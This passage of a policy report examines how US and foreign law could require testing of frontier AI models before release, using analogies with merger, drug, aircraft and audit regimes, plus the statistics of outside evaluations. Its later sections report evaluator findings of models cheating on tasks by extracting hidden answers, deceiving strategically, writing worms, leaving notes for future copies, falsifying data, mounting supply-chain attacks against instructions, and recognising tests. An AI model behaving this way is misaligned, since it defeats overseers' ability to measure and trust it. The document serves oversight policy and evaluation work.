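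The government can also argue that the case is moot because it has lifted the controls. Legion could answer that Lutnick expressly kept the option of restoring them. Either way, a court would have struggled to help in June because Anthropic switched off its models within hours. Anthropic had strong reasons not to defy the order, which was backed by criminal penalties and came while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" available to the administration, which seems fair for those 18 days.

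### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown officials what the model could do and limited the launch "at their request". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

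OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and none of these accounts mentions an order or a licence requirement. The framework under Trump's June order didn't exist yet. OpenAI would apparently have broken no law if it had ignored the request and launched to everyone on June 26.

OpenAI might still have faced consequences for refusing. Commerce had forced Anthropic's best models offline two weeks earlier and could have sent OpenAI a similar letter. Sacks said Anthropic received its letter after refusing a request. OpenAI said it disliked the process and did not want it to become the "long-term default". Dean Ball, who co-wrote *Kicking the Tires* and formerly advised the administration, said the country had acquired an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. This is a convincing description of how the companies behaved that June, but OpenAI remained legally free to release the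 model. The informality also hurt customers that officials left off the list, because they had no decision to appeal.

The restriction lasted 13 days, and it is unclear what anyone learned from it. OpenAI had judged that Sol fell short of its own "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one. The company planned two more weeks of testing by people anyway, so the restriction may have delayed it by less than 13 days. Officials don't appear to have published a test result or a reason for ending the limits.

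### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

Ball and Frazier did not discuss export controls in May, five weeks before the Fable directive. Their doubts about mandatory vetting concerned three other laws.

Congress passed the first of those laws, the Defense Production Act, in 1950 so that the government could obtain what it needed from industry in an emergency. As Ball and Frazier describe it, Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them first. Title III supports production of critical goods through loan guarantees and grants. Title VII contains various supporting powers, including one to gather information from companies. The government has commonly used that power to look for weak points in industries that supply the military, and Ball and Frazier think demanding a whole model goes well beyond it.

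The government can reasonably reply that Title VII of the Defense Production Act allows it to take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and property, and that a developer's test results are records. The reporting duty Biden imposed in 2023 already rested on the Act. A later president could argue that a model capable of attacking power grids affects the country's readiness for war more directly than most factories do. This would support a demand for evidence the developer already has, but it is much weaker support for compelling new tests or delaying a release.

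Title I also lets the president allocate materials and services for national defence. But the president can use this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Congress wrote that provision for shortages, whereas the government's worry about a model like Mythos is that too many people could have it.

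The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss it and the Communications Act of 1934 because they expect courts to reject such stretched readings of these laws.

Harvard Law Review takes the emergency law more seriously. Its partial reply is that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government has less need to prove that something left the country. An existing emergency, declared in Executive Order 13873, also concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology, but that order deals with technology coming into the United States. The emergency law also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", a limit connected with free speech,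 and Legion argues that it protects a model's answers. Harvard Law Review concludes that emergency law would be an even weaker basis than export law. It would be weakest against a launch confined to American users, because the government would have to find a foreign interest in a transaction between an American company and an American customer.

### Interrupting access and requiring evidence

In the earlier example, where 10 of 20 tests, including the biological ones, are missing after 30 days, the developer may release the model on day 31 unless Commerce writes to it first. If Commerce did write, the developer would need a licence before serving foreign nationals. The burden of proof would also move to the developer, which would not know what would satisfy officials.

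The missing tests wouldn't give Commerce a legal reason to send the letter, even though this looks like a power to withhold approval. Section 744.22 requires the department to find an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users will get the model, and the absence of biological tests is little evidence of that. Section 4817 is broader, since Commerce could try to classify a whole group of advanced models as an emerging technology. But it would be controlling those models because of what they can do, and it could apply the same control to one that had passed all 20 tests. Officials might send a letter anyway, and limited court review would make it hard to stop them.

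The developer could also comply with the letter and still release the model in the United States. Anthropic shut out Americans only because it couldn't tell them from foreigners in time. A company that verified citizenship and residence in advance could open the model to millions of people on day 31 without doing any biological tests. The export rules would not require it to finish them. It would have to keep the model from many of its own researchers, which might hurt it more than losing foreign sales.

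In the Fable case, government testers had worked on the model before launch, but the directive still came three days after it. The directive followed a report from a private company that was also an investor in the developer. CAISI tested the safeguards during the talks, but no statute made its approval necessary or sufficient for lifting the controls. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so if half the tests on a new model were missing, it could tell the Commerce Secretary. He could then ask the developer to wait, look for grounds in export law to stop the release, or do nothing.

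## What happens when a developer refuses or the evidence falls short

If half the tests on a new model are missing in the United States today, what happens next depends on the Commerce Secretary. A statute can specify in advance what the developer may do if it refuses access, if the examiner runs out of time, or if the examiner reports that it still can't tell whether the model is safe. AI laws and bills differ on these points, while laws on mergers, medicines and aircraft have had settled answers for decades.

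### One model under four regimes

Suppose a large American developer plans to release a model called Heron in Illinois and the EU in March 2028. Heron is unusually good at biology. An examiner wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has shown that it could. The table assumes that the Illinois and EU rules stay as they are and that Congress passes the American AI Security Act as introduced.

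| Regime | Developer refuses access | Examiner runs out of time | Examiner reports insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement (voluntary) | Release lawful | Release lawful | Release lawful |
| Illinois audit (duty begins in 2028) | Release lawful, but the refusal may bring a fine | Release lawful | Release lawful |
| EU evaluation power (in force) | Release lawful unless the Commission restricts the model; the refusal may bring a fine | Release lawful unless the Commission restricts the model | The same, but the Commission may lack the power to restrict a model on this ground |
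| American AI Security Act (bill) | Release unlawful | Release lawful after 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Release unlawful if the NSA recommends more tests and the developer skips them; otherwise lawful |

A developer that refuses CAISI breaks no law. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI reflected updated memoranda of understanding. Such documents usually record the parties' intentions without creating duties a court would enforce.

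In Illinois, a developer that withheld necessary records from the auditor would probably break only the audit rules, so it could still deploy Heron. The EU can impose a much larger fine for a refusal, but the fine doesn't make the launch unlawful either.

The American AI Security Act would make NSA access a condition of release, so launching Heron without it would break the law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also make access a condition of release. Its text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, so a developer that kept Heron on the market for a year would owe at least $365 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

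MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy once the government missed its deadline. This may leave a loophole. If the 60-day period began when the developer told the NSA about Heron, the developer could withhold access until the period ended and then claim that the government had missed its deadline. A court would probably reject that argument from a developer that never gave access, because giving access is a separate duty. It might find the case harder if the developer had supplied a working version on day 50. Congress could avoid the dispute by starting the period when the NSA confirms that it has everything it asked for.

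Under all four regimes, the developer can release Heron once the examiner runs out of time. The power to compel access would still help the examiner before then. The NSA would have full access throughout its review, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, whereas a developer could end CAISI's access after a week. But on day 61 the NSA would have no more power than CAISI to keep Heron off the market.

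If the NSA finished its review and wrote only that it couldn't tell whether Heron was dangerous, the developer would have no recommendation to carry out and could launch. If the NSA instead recommended finishing the biological tests, it could hold Heron back on the same evidence. Because the outcome would depend on how an official worded the letter, an experienced examiner would learn to phrase every doubt as a recommendation.

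In Illinois, the state may see only part of an auditor's complaint about missing evidence, because the Act's section on audits gives officials access only to the redacted report. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected officials to obtain more than this sometimes, since the Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them.

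So far, voluntary agreements have produced more testing than legal compulsion. CAISI has run dozens of evaluations, while the EU doesn't appear to have compelled any. But CAISI has had agreements since 2024, and the Commission had held its powers for only four months by early December. Still, most developers apparently give examiners access when asked, so a legal right of access is most useful against the rare developer that refuses, and for obtaining records that a cooperative developer would rather withhold. Such a right may also make developers more guarded. An engineer who would have mentioned an odd result to CAISI informally may send every answer through a lawyer once those answers can support a fine.

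### Mergers can go ahead when the government is silent

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may complete the deal. Either agency can issue a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies must then wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied.

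This rule solves the problem of developers that stall, because a company that withholds documents extends its own wait. The second 30 days don't begin until it has handed them over. If the company and the agency disagree about whether the company has complied, the agency can ask a court to extend the waiting period. To block the merger itself, the government still has to sue and prove that the deal's effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", the standard in the Clayton Act.

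The US antitrust agencies issue second requests, which extend the waiting period, for only about 2 percent of the deals reported to them, so most companies wait no more than a month. AI bills could copy this by requiring developers to notify the examiner of every new version and wait a short time, while the examiner picks the few that need a longer review.

Merger review also shows what happens when the examiner is overwhelmed. In August 2021, during a surge in filings, the FTC began writing to companies whose investigations it couldn't finish in time, warning that the investigation remained open and that they would close the deal at their own risk. The companies could lawfully go ahead, and the FTC could still sue later. But undoing a merger is hard. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued over the purchase in 2020 and lost in November 2025. An AI examiner that let Heron be released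 with a warning letter would find the release just as hard to undo, and harder if the developer had published the weights.

The FRONTIER Act also puts the burden on the government, although it lets the government act first. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer could ask for an expedited hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an order restricting its model. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section of the bill, so it might prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 directive on that ground. Lau and colleagues mention that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have authority to halt "catastrophically risky" models, wording that also suggests officials would need evidence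 of danger.

### Medicines need a yes

American drug law once worked much like merger review. Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was thin. She hadn't shown that thalidomide was dangerous, but she kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide.

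Kelsey's case is the best historical argument for letting an examiner hold back a product when the evidence for its safety is insufficient. But the outcome depended heavily on one reviewer's persistence, because the drug would have gone on sale if she had missed a deadline. Later in 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a company now can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

The FDA must refuse to approve a drug if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe for use". It must also refuse if the company lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The law gives the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. In practice, the FDA aims to decide most standard applications for new kinds of drug within 10 months of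 accepting them for review, and priority applications within six. If the agency misses its target date, the company must keep waiting for a decision.

Clinical trials follow a different rule. A company may start giving an experimental drug to volunteers 30 days after it sends the FDA its plans, unless the agency imposes a hold. One permitted reason for a hold is that the plans don't contain enough information to assess the risks. Congress could adopt a similar rule for an AI examiner. Heron could then be released after 30 days unless the NSA imposed a hold, which it could do because nobody had finished the biological tests.

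The rule for trials is tolerable partly because a trial usually exposes few people. A similar law might let a developer share Heron with selected partners if officials haven't responded within 30 days, but require their approval before general release. The law would need to define "partner" narrowly, or developers could share the model widely before it was approved. While thalidomide's application was pending, Merrell gave more than 2 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for loosely supervised "trials". Some American babies were born with the defects even though Kelsey refused to approve the drug.

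Congress has reversed a default more recently for industrial chemicals. A manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and it used to be able to start if the agency did nothing. A 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA to reach a decision first, and to restrict or prohibit the chemical if the information is insufficient for "a reasoned evaluation". If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the agency seldom finished on time. The amendment gave the EPA a stronger power than any AI examiner in the table would have, and companies have faced delays as a result.

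### Aircraft certificates and auditors' opinions

An aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer must show that the design meets the agency's airworthiness standards, and the FAA must find that no feature makes it unsafe. A design is never approved by default, however long the FAA takes, and an application for a large airliner generally expires after five years unless the FAA extends it. Aviation can work this way because the standards are detailed and public, so a manufacturer knows years before the first test flight what it has to demonstrate.

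Financial auditors have no power to stop a company from doing business. An auditor that can't obtain enough evidence may qualify its opinion or issue a disclaimer, in which it declines to state whether the accounts are fair. When the company itself caused the lack of evidence, American auditing standards ordinarily call for a disclaimer. A listed company must file audited accounts within 60 to 90 days of its financial year end, depending on its size, and the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't accept accounts with a disclaimer as audited. A company without acceptable accounts may lose its quick route to selling new shares, and its stock exchange can begin delisting it.

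Ernst & Young, the auditor of the AI server maker Super Micro Computer, resigned in October 2024, saying it was unwilling to be associated with the company's financial statements. The shares fell by about a third in a day, but Super Micro continued to sell servers throughout. Nasdaq gave it until late February 2025 to file its annual report, and the company met the deadline with a new auditor.

Illinois has enacted only the first half of this arrangement. Its auditor can report that the developer withheld evidence, but no other rule imposes consequences for an unsatisfactory report. The legislature could add one without asking the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. For example, it could bar a developer whose auditor disclaimed an opinion from selling to the state until the developer obtained a clean one.

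| Regime | Standard | Time limit | If the authority or auditor hasn't finished | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review | Effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" | 30 days, then 30 more after both sides comply with a second request | The deal can close | The second period doesn't start |
| US clinical trials | No unreasonable risk to volunteers, and enough information to judge | 30 days | The trial can start | The FDA can impose a hold |
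| US drug approval | Safe, with "substantial evidence" that it works | 180 days by statute; usual targets of six or 10 months | The company can't sell | The FDA must refuse |
| US type certificate | Meets airworthiness standards, with no unsafe feature | None for the FAA | The manufacturer gets no certificate | The manufacturer gets no certificate |
| Audit of a listed US company | Enough appropriate evidence for an opinion | 60 to 90 days after year-end to file | The filing is late | The auditor qualifies or disclaims its opinion |

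### The price of waiting

Drug approval provides the best evidence of the harm a default against release can do. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 reform. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. His figures probably overstate the reform's effect, because new drugs also became rarer in other countries in those years.

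From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for finishing reviews. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years to unsafe drugs. The estimate of losses covers only drugs that companies later withdrew, so it leaves out side effects from drugs that stayed on the market, but the gain from speed is still large.

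Congress achieved this gain without changing the default rule. A company still couldn't sell a drug until the FDA approved it, but the agency approved drugs sooner because it had more staff. Supporters of AI review can fairly cite this when opponents warn of endless queues, though they would need to secure funding and then find people who know how to test frontier models.

The target dates may also have caused safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about five times higher in the deadline group. The estimate is imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed the finding in the same journal. But the concern applies strongly to the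 American AI Security Act, because an NSA reviewer on day 59 would know that the developer could launch on day 61 whatever the state of the tests.

An examiner should wait for missing tests when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *D* is the cost of the delay, *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *p* is the chance that the tests would reveal the danger and lead the developer to fix it. If a month's delay costs $500 million and an attack using the model would cost $50 billion, the examiner should wait whenever *p* is above 1 percent. If the attack would cost $1 billion, *p* has to be above 50 percent. But nobody has a reliable figure for *p*, and *D* should include losses at hospitals and banks that the delayed model could have helped to defend.

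In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how the standard of evidence for a new drug should vary with the disease. The conventional limit in a drug trial is a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they found that a chance of 24 to 28 percent would serve patients better. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best figure was below 2 percent. An AI law could likewise require more evidence about biological weapons than about fraud. A single waiting period for every danger is simpler to administer, but it will be too long for some dangers and too short for others.

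### The Boeing 737 MAX

A mistaken approval can also do great harm, and requiring official approval doesn't guarantee that anyone independent has examined the evidence. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

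The FAA had the power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed them 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans. Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS, a flight-control system, much more powerful than its early safety documents described, and key FAA officials didn't know. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

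Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for generations, and American air travel became extremely safe during that time. Boeing was also hurrying to match a new Airbus model, which may have mattered as much. But the case is a warning for plans that would let AI developers pay private bodies to verify them. Virginia recently enacted SB 384, which requires officials to study whether such a system would work, according to DLA Piper (2026). The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least work for a separate firm and report directly to the Commerce Department, whereas Boeing's delegates were employed by Boeing.

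The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the burden of proof can shift after approval. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day. On March 12, 2019, the FAA's acting head said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He grounded it the next day, after new satellite data linked the two crashes.

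China and the United States had much the same evidence on March 12, but Chinese officials wanted proof that the plane was safe, while the FAA wanted proof that it was unsafe. Before certifying the plane, the FAA would also have asked Boeing to prove it was safe. Once a model had millions of users, an AI examiner would probably want proof that it was unsafe, as the FAA did, which is an argument for asking hard questions before release.

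### Models that change every few months

Critics of these comparisons point out that an airliner design lasts for decades and a medicine's molecule never changes, while a developer may update a frontier model every few months. People also use the same model to write poems, find software flaws and plan experiments. By the time an examiner had approved Heron for all its uses, the developer might have replaced it.

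The objection about uses is weaker than it looks. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but doctors can prescribe it for others. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) found in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses. An AI examiner also wouldn't have to approve every use. It could check only whether a model gives serious help with a short list of catastrophic acts, and not review harmless uses such as writing poetry.

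Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators might eventually authorise release based on independent tests of a model together with its safeguards. If the tests didn't show that the combination was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Missing evidence would therefore delay a release, and the developer would know what it needed to do to proceed.

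An approval needs to cover a model's safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards, and an examiner could have approved Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations only. The examiner would also have to be able to revoke the approval, since someone found a way around Fable's safeguards almost at once. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the examiner would have to judge the model without them.

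*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) tries to turn the decision into a formula. It is one engineer's blueprint, and no government has adopted it, but its rule for missing evidence is unusually precise. Each authorisation would cover a model, its data, the actions it can take, its human supervision, its shutdown controls and its intended use. Before any scoring, software would check that all the required kinds of evidence were present. If any were missing, the authority would deny approval or pass the case to a person.

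The system would then score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. The deployment would pass only if every score reached a threshold. For the most dangerous uses, the bottom of each score's confidence interval would have to reach it too. Suppose the threshold is 70 and Heron scores 80 for control. With 20 tests, the interval might run from 73 to 87, and Heron would pass on control. With only 10, it might run from 60 to 100, and Heron would fail. Because thin evidence widens the interval, the burden of proof is on the developer.

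The formula has three problems. As Saparning defines risk and third-party effects, a higher score seems to mean more harm, so the rule would make sense only if those scales were reversed. A confidence interval reflects only the tests that someone thought to run. And the requirement for an intended use suits a hospital's diagnostic tool much better than a chatbot open to everyone.

Frequent updates are the harder problem. Illinois requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. If release depended on approval, a developer would have a strong reason to call most changes minor. Boeing had a similar reason with the MAX, which the FAA approved as an amendment to a 1967 type certificate. This spared Boeing from meeting some newer standards, and MCAS looked like a small part of the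 change.

FDA rules for medical devices offer a partial solution. Since a 2022 amendment, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes what the manufacturer may change, how it will test each change and what results it must get. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but needs one for anything outside the plan. Similarly, an AI developer could get permission in advance to adjust Heron's tone or speed, provided that a fixed set of biological and cyber tests showed no increase in ability. A version that failed those tests would go back to the examiner, however small the change to the model.

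## Whether outside examiners can gather enough evidence before release

Suppose an examiner asks a model 300 times for help with a forbidden task, and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals is (1 − *p*)^300. The examiner can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *n* trials gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials the limit is about 1 percent, so a model that refused every time could still fail once in 100 attempts.

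Whether a 1 percent failure rate is safe enough depends partly on how often people make such requests. If they made 100,000, it would produce 1,000 harmful answers. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials. An examiner might manage that with short questions that software can mark, but not with long tasks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a UK AISI test of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. A successful run took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Three million runs at that price would cost nearly $1.3 billion. Even 300 runs in a 30-day window would need about 18 copies of the test network running continuously.

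Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less work than showing that it is safe. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra broke into the simulated network in all 11 runs it completed. By the same arithmetic, its true success rate under those conditions was at least 76 percent. If all 11 attempts had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 24 percent. A handful of runs can therefore sometimes be enough if the law makes the authority prove danger. A law that makes the developer prove safety has to specify how rare a safety failure must be, since no number of clean trials can bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to zero.

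### Why real tests prove less

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, and examiners seldom have them. They usually write a modest number of scenarios and run each one many times. If 300 trials consist of 30 runs in each of 10 scenarios, and the model reacts the same way whenever it meets a given scenario, the examiner has really done 10 trials. The limit then rises from 1 percent to 26 percent. For less extreme cases, statisticians calculate an effective number of trials:

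*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs in each scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the limit is about 7 percent.

Users also behave differently from testers. An examiner measures how often a model fails on requests like the ones the examiner wrote, whereas an attacker looks for a request that works and then repeats or shares it. A failure that appears once in 10,000 trials can become routine for people who know which request causes it. Testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and someone still got around them within days of release.

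Results also depend on how much effort testers put in. AISI found in 2026 that an agent's measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on the computing power it may use. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's specialists found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with another technique and produced an attack that worked about half the time. An examiner who had to report before that further analysis would have wrongly concluded that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws.

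### Access and time

A few developers and examiners have published enough to show what resources outside examiners had. The table draws on a report by METR (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model and what safeguards it added. Apollo Research is a private evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage.

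| Examiner and model | What the examiner received | Time for testing | When the findings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Not given | June 26, 2026, 13 days before general release |
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4 | An early version | Not given | With the release, in May 2025 |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra | A near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | Three days | September 3, 2026, the day the rollout began |
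| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra | The model before release, with its cyber filters switched off for at least one test | "Limited", with no figure | A summary on September 3, a fuller account on September 28 |

Apollo's three days with Astra is the only testing period whose length is stated, and it is a tenth of the maximum window in Trump's June order. A law with a fixed testing period would at least require developers and examiners to record when access began.

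### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard set of software tasks and found that the model often cheated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same test software.

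The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. It was about 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95 percent range for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

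If a statute required further review of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether Sol needed review would depend on how cheating was scored. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, would put Sol below the threshold, while either alternative would put it above. The same problem could arise in many other tests, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

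METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an examiner with the power to withhold release would have been relying on the applicant's own figures. Medicines regulators also rely on applicants' figures, but they can inspect the places where a company ran its trials.

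The lack of a robust score doesn't seem to have delayed the release. OpenAI gave selected partners access to Sol on the day METR published its report, and the two-week restriction that followed was due to a government request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published when the model became generally available, places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Apollo's advice against a release

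In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4. Most of the scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo found that the model deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. It also saw the model try to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic harm when it schemed. But Apollo still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

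Anthropic agreed that the behaviour was highly concerning and wrote that it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a user arrives. Anthropic had reduced this tendency before releasing the final model. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version, and relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market.

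Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo had examined, so it didn't simply ignore the warning. Its explanation is also plausible, given how artificial the scenarios were. The weak point is that Anthropic alone decided the advice no longer applied. The tests already existed, and repeating them on the new version would probably have taken days.

An examiner needs access to an early version, so that the developer has time to fix what the examiner finds, and to the final version, because the release decision has to be about the version people will use. A law could keep the second round of testing short by requiring the examiner to repeat only the tests that an earlier version failed, plus a sample of the others in case the fixes caused new problems.

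Apollo had more computing power and a near-final version when it examined Astra in 2026. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. With only 300 runs, Apollo would have had a 60 percent chance of seeing no falsification. Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 runs with prompts that explained the harm false data would cause. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on the falsification rate with those prompts is 0.015 percent. Still, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had little time and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

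### UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI wrote a new test for Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where the internet appeared to be available by accident, to see whether the model would leave the exercise and mount a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. According to OpenAI, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even the second result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

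AISI published its own account 25 days after the rollout began. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The other account's figure of 60 out of 499 is only 12 percent, so the two accounts must cover different runs or count attacks differently. Both describe the model without the filters OpenAI adds to block such activity, so neither measures the risk from the finished product.

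AISI also ran out of time to complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra during long tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that limited testing time reduced the depth of AISI's analysis, but lawfully released the model anyway. This resembles the invented case of an examiner with half its tests unfinished on day 31, except that OpenAI published a note about what was missing.

AISI's most striking result appeared on December 1, almost three months into the rollout. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed. No examiner could have built that test within a 30-day window. A finding this late could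 support a recall, but it can't inform the decision to allow the first release.

The result also has important limits. A network configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a better set-up or a human guide might have made the models more effective.

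### When a model recognises the test

Apollo checked Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. It found them in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

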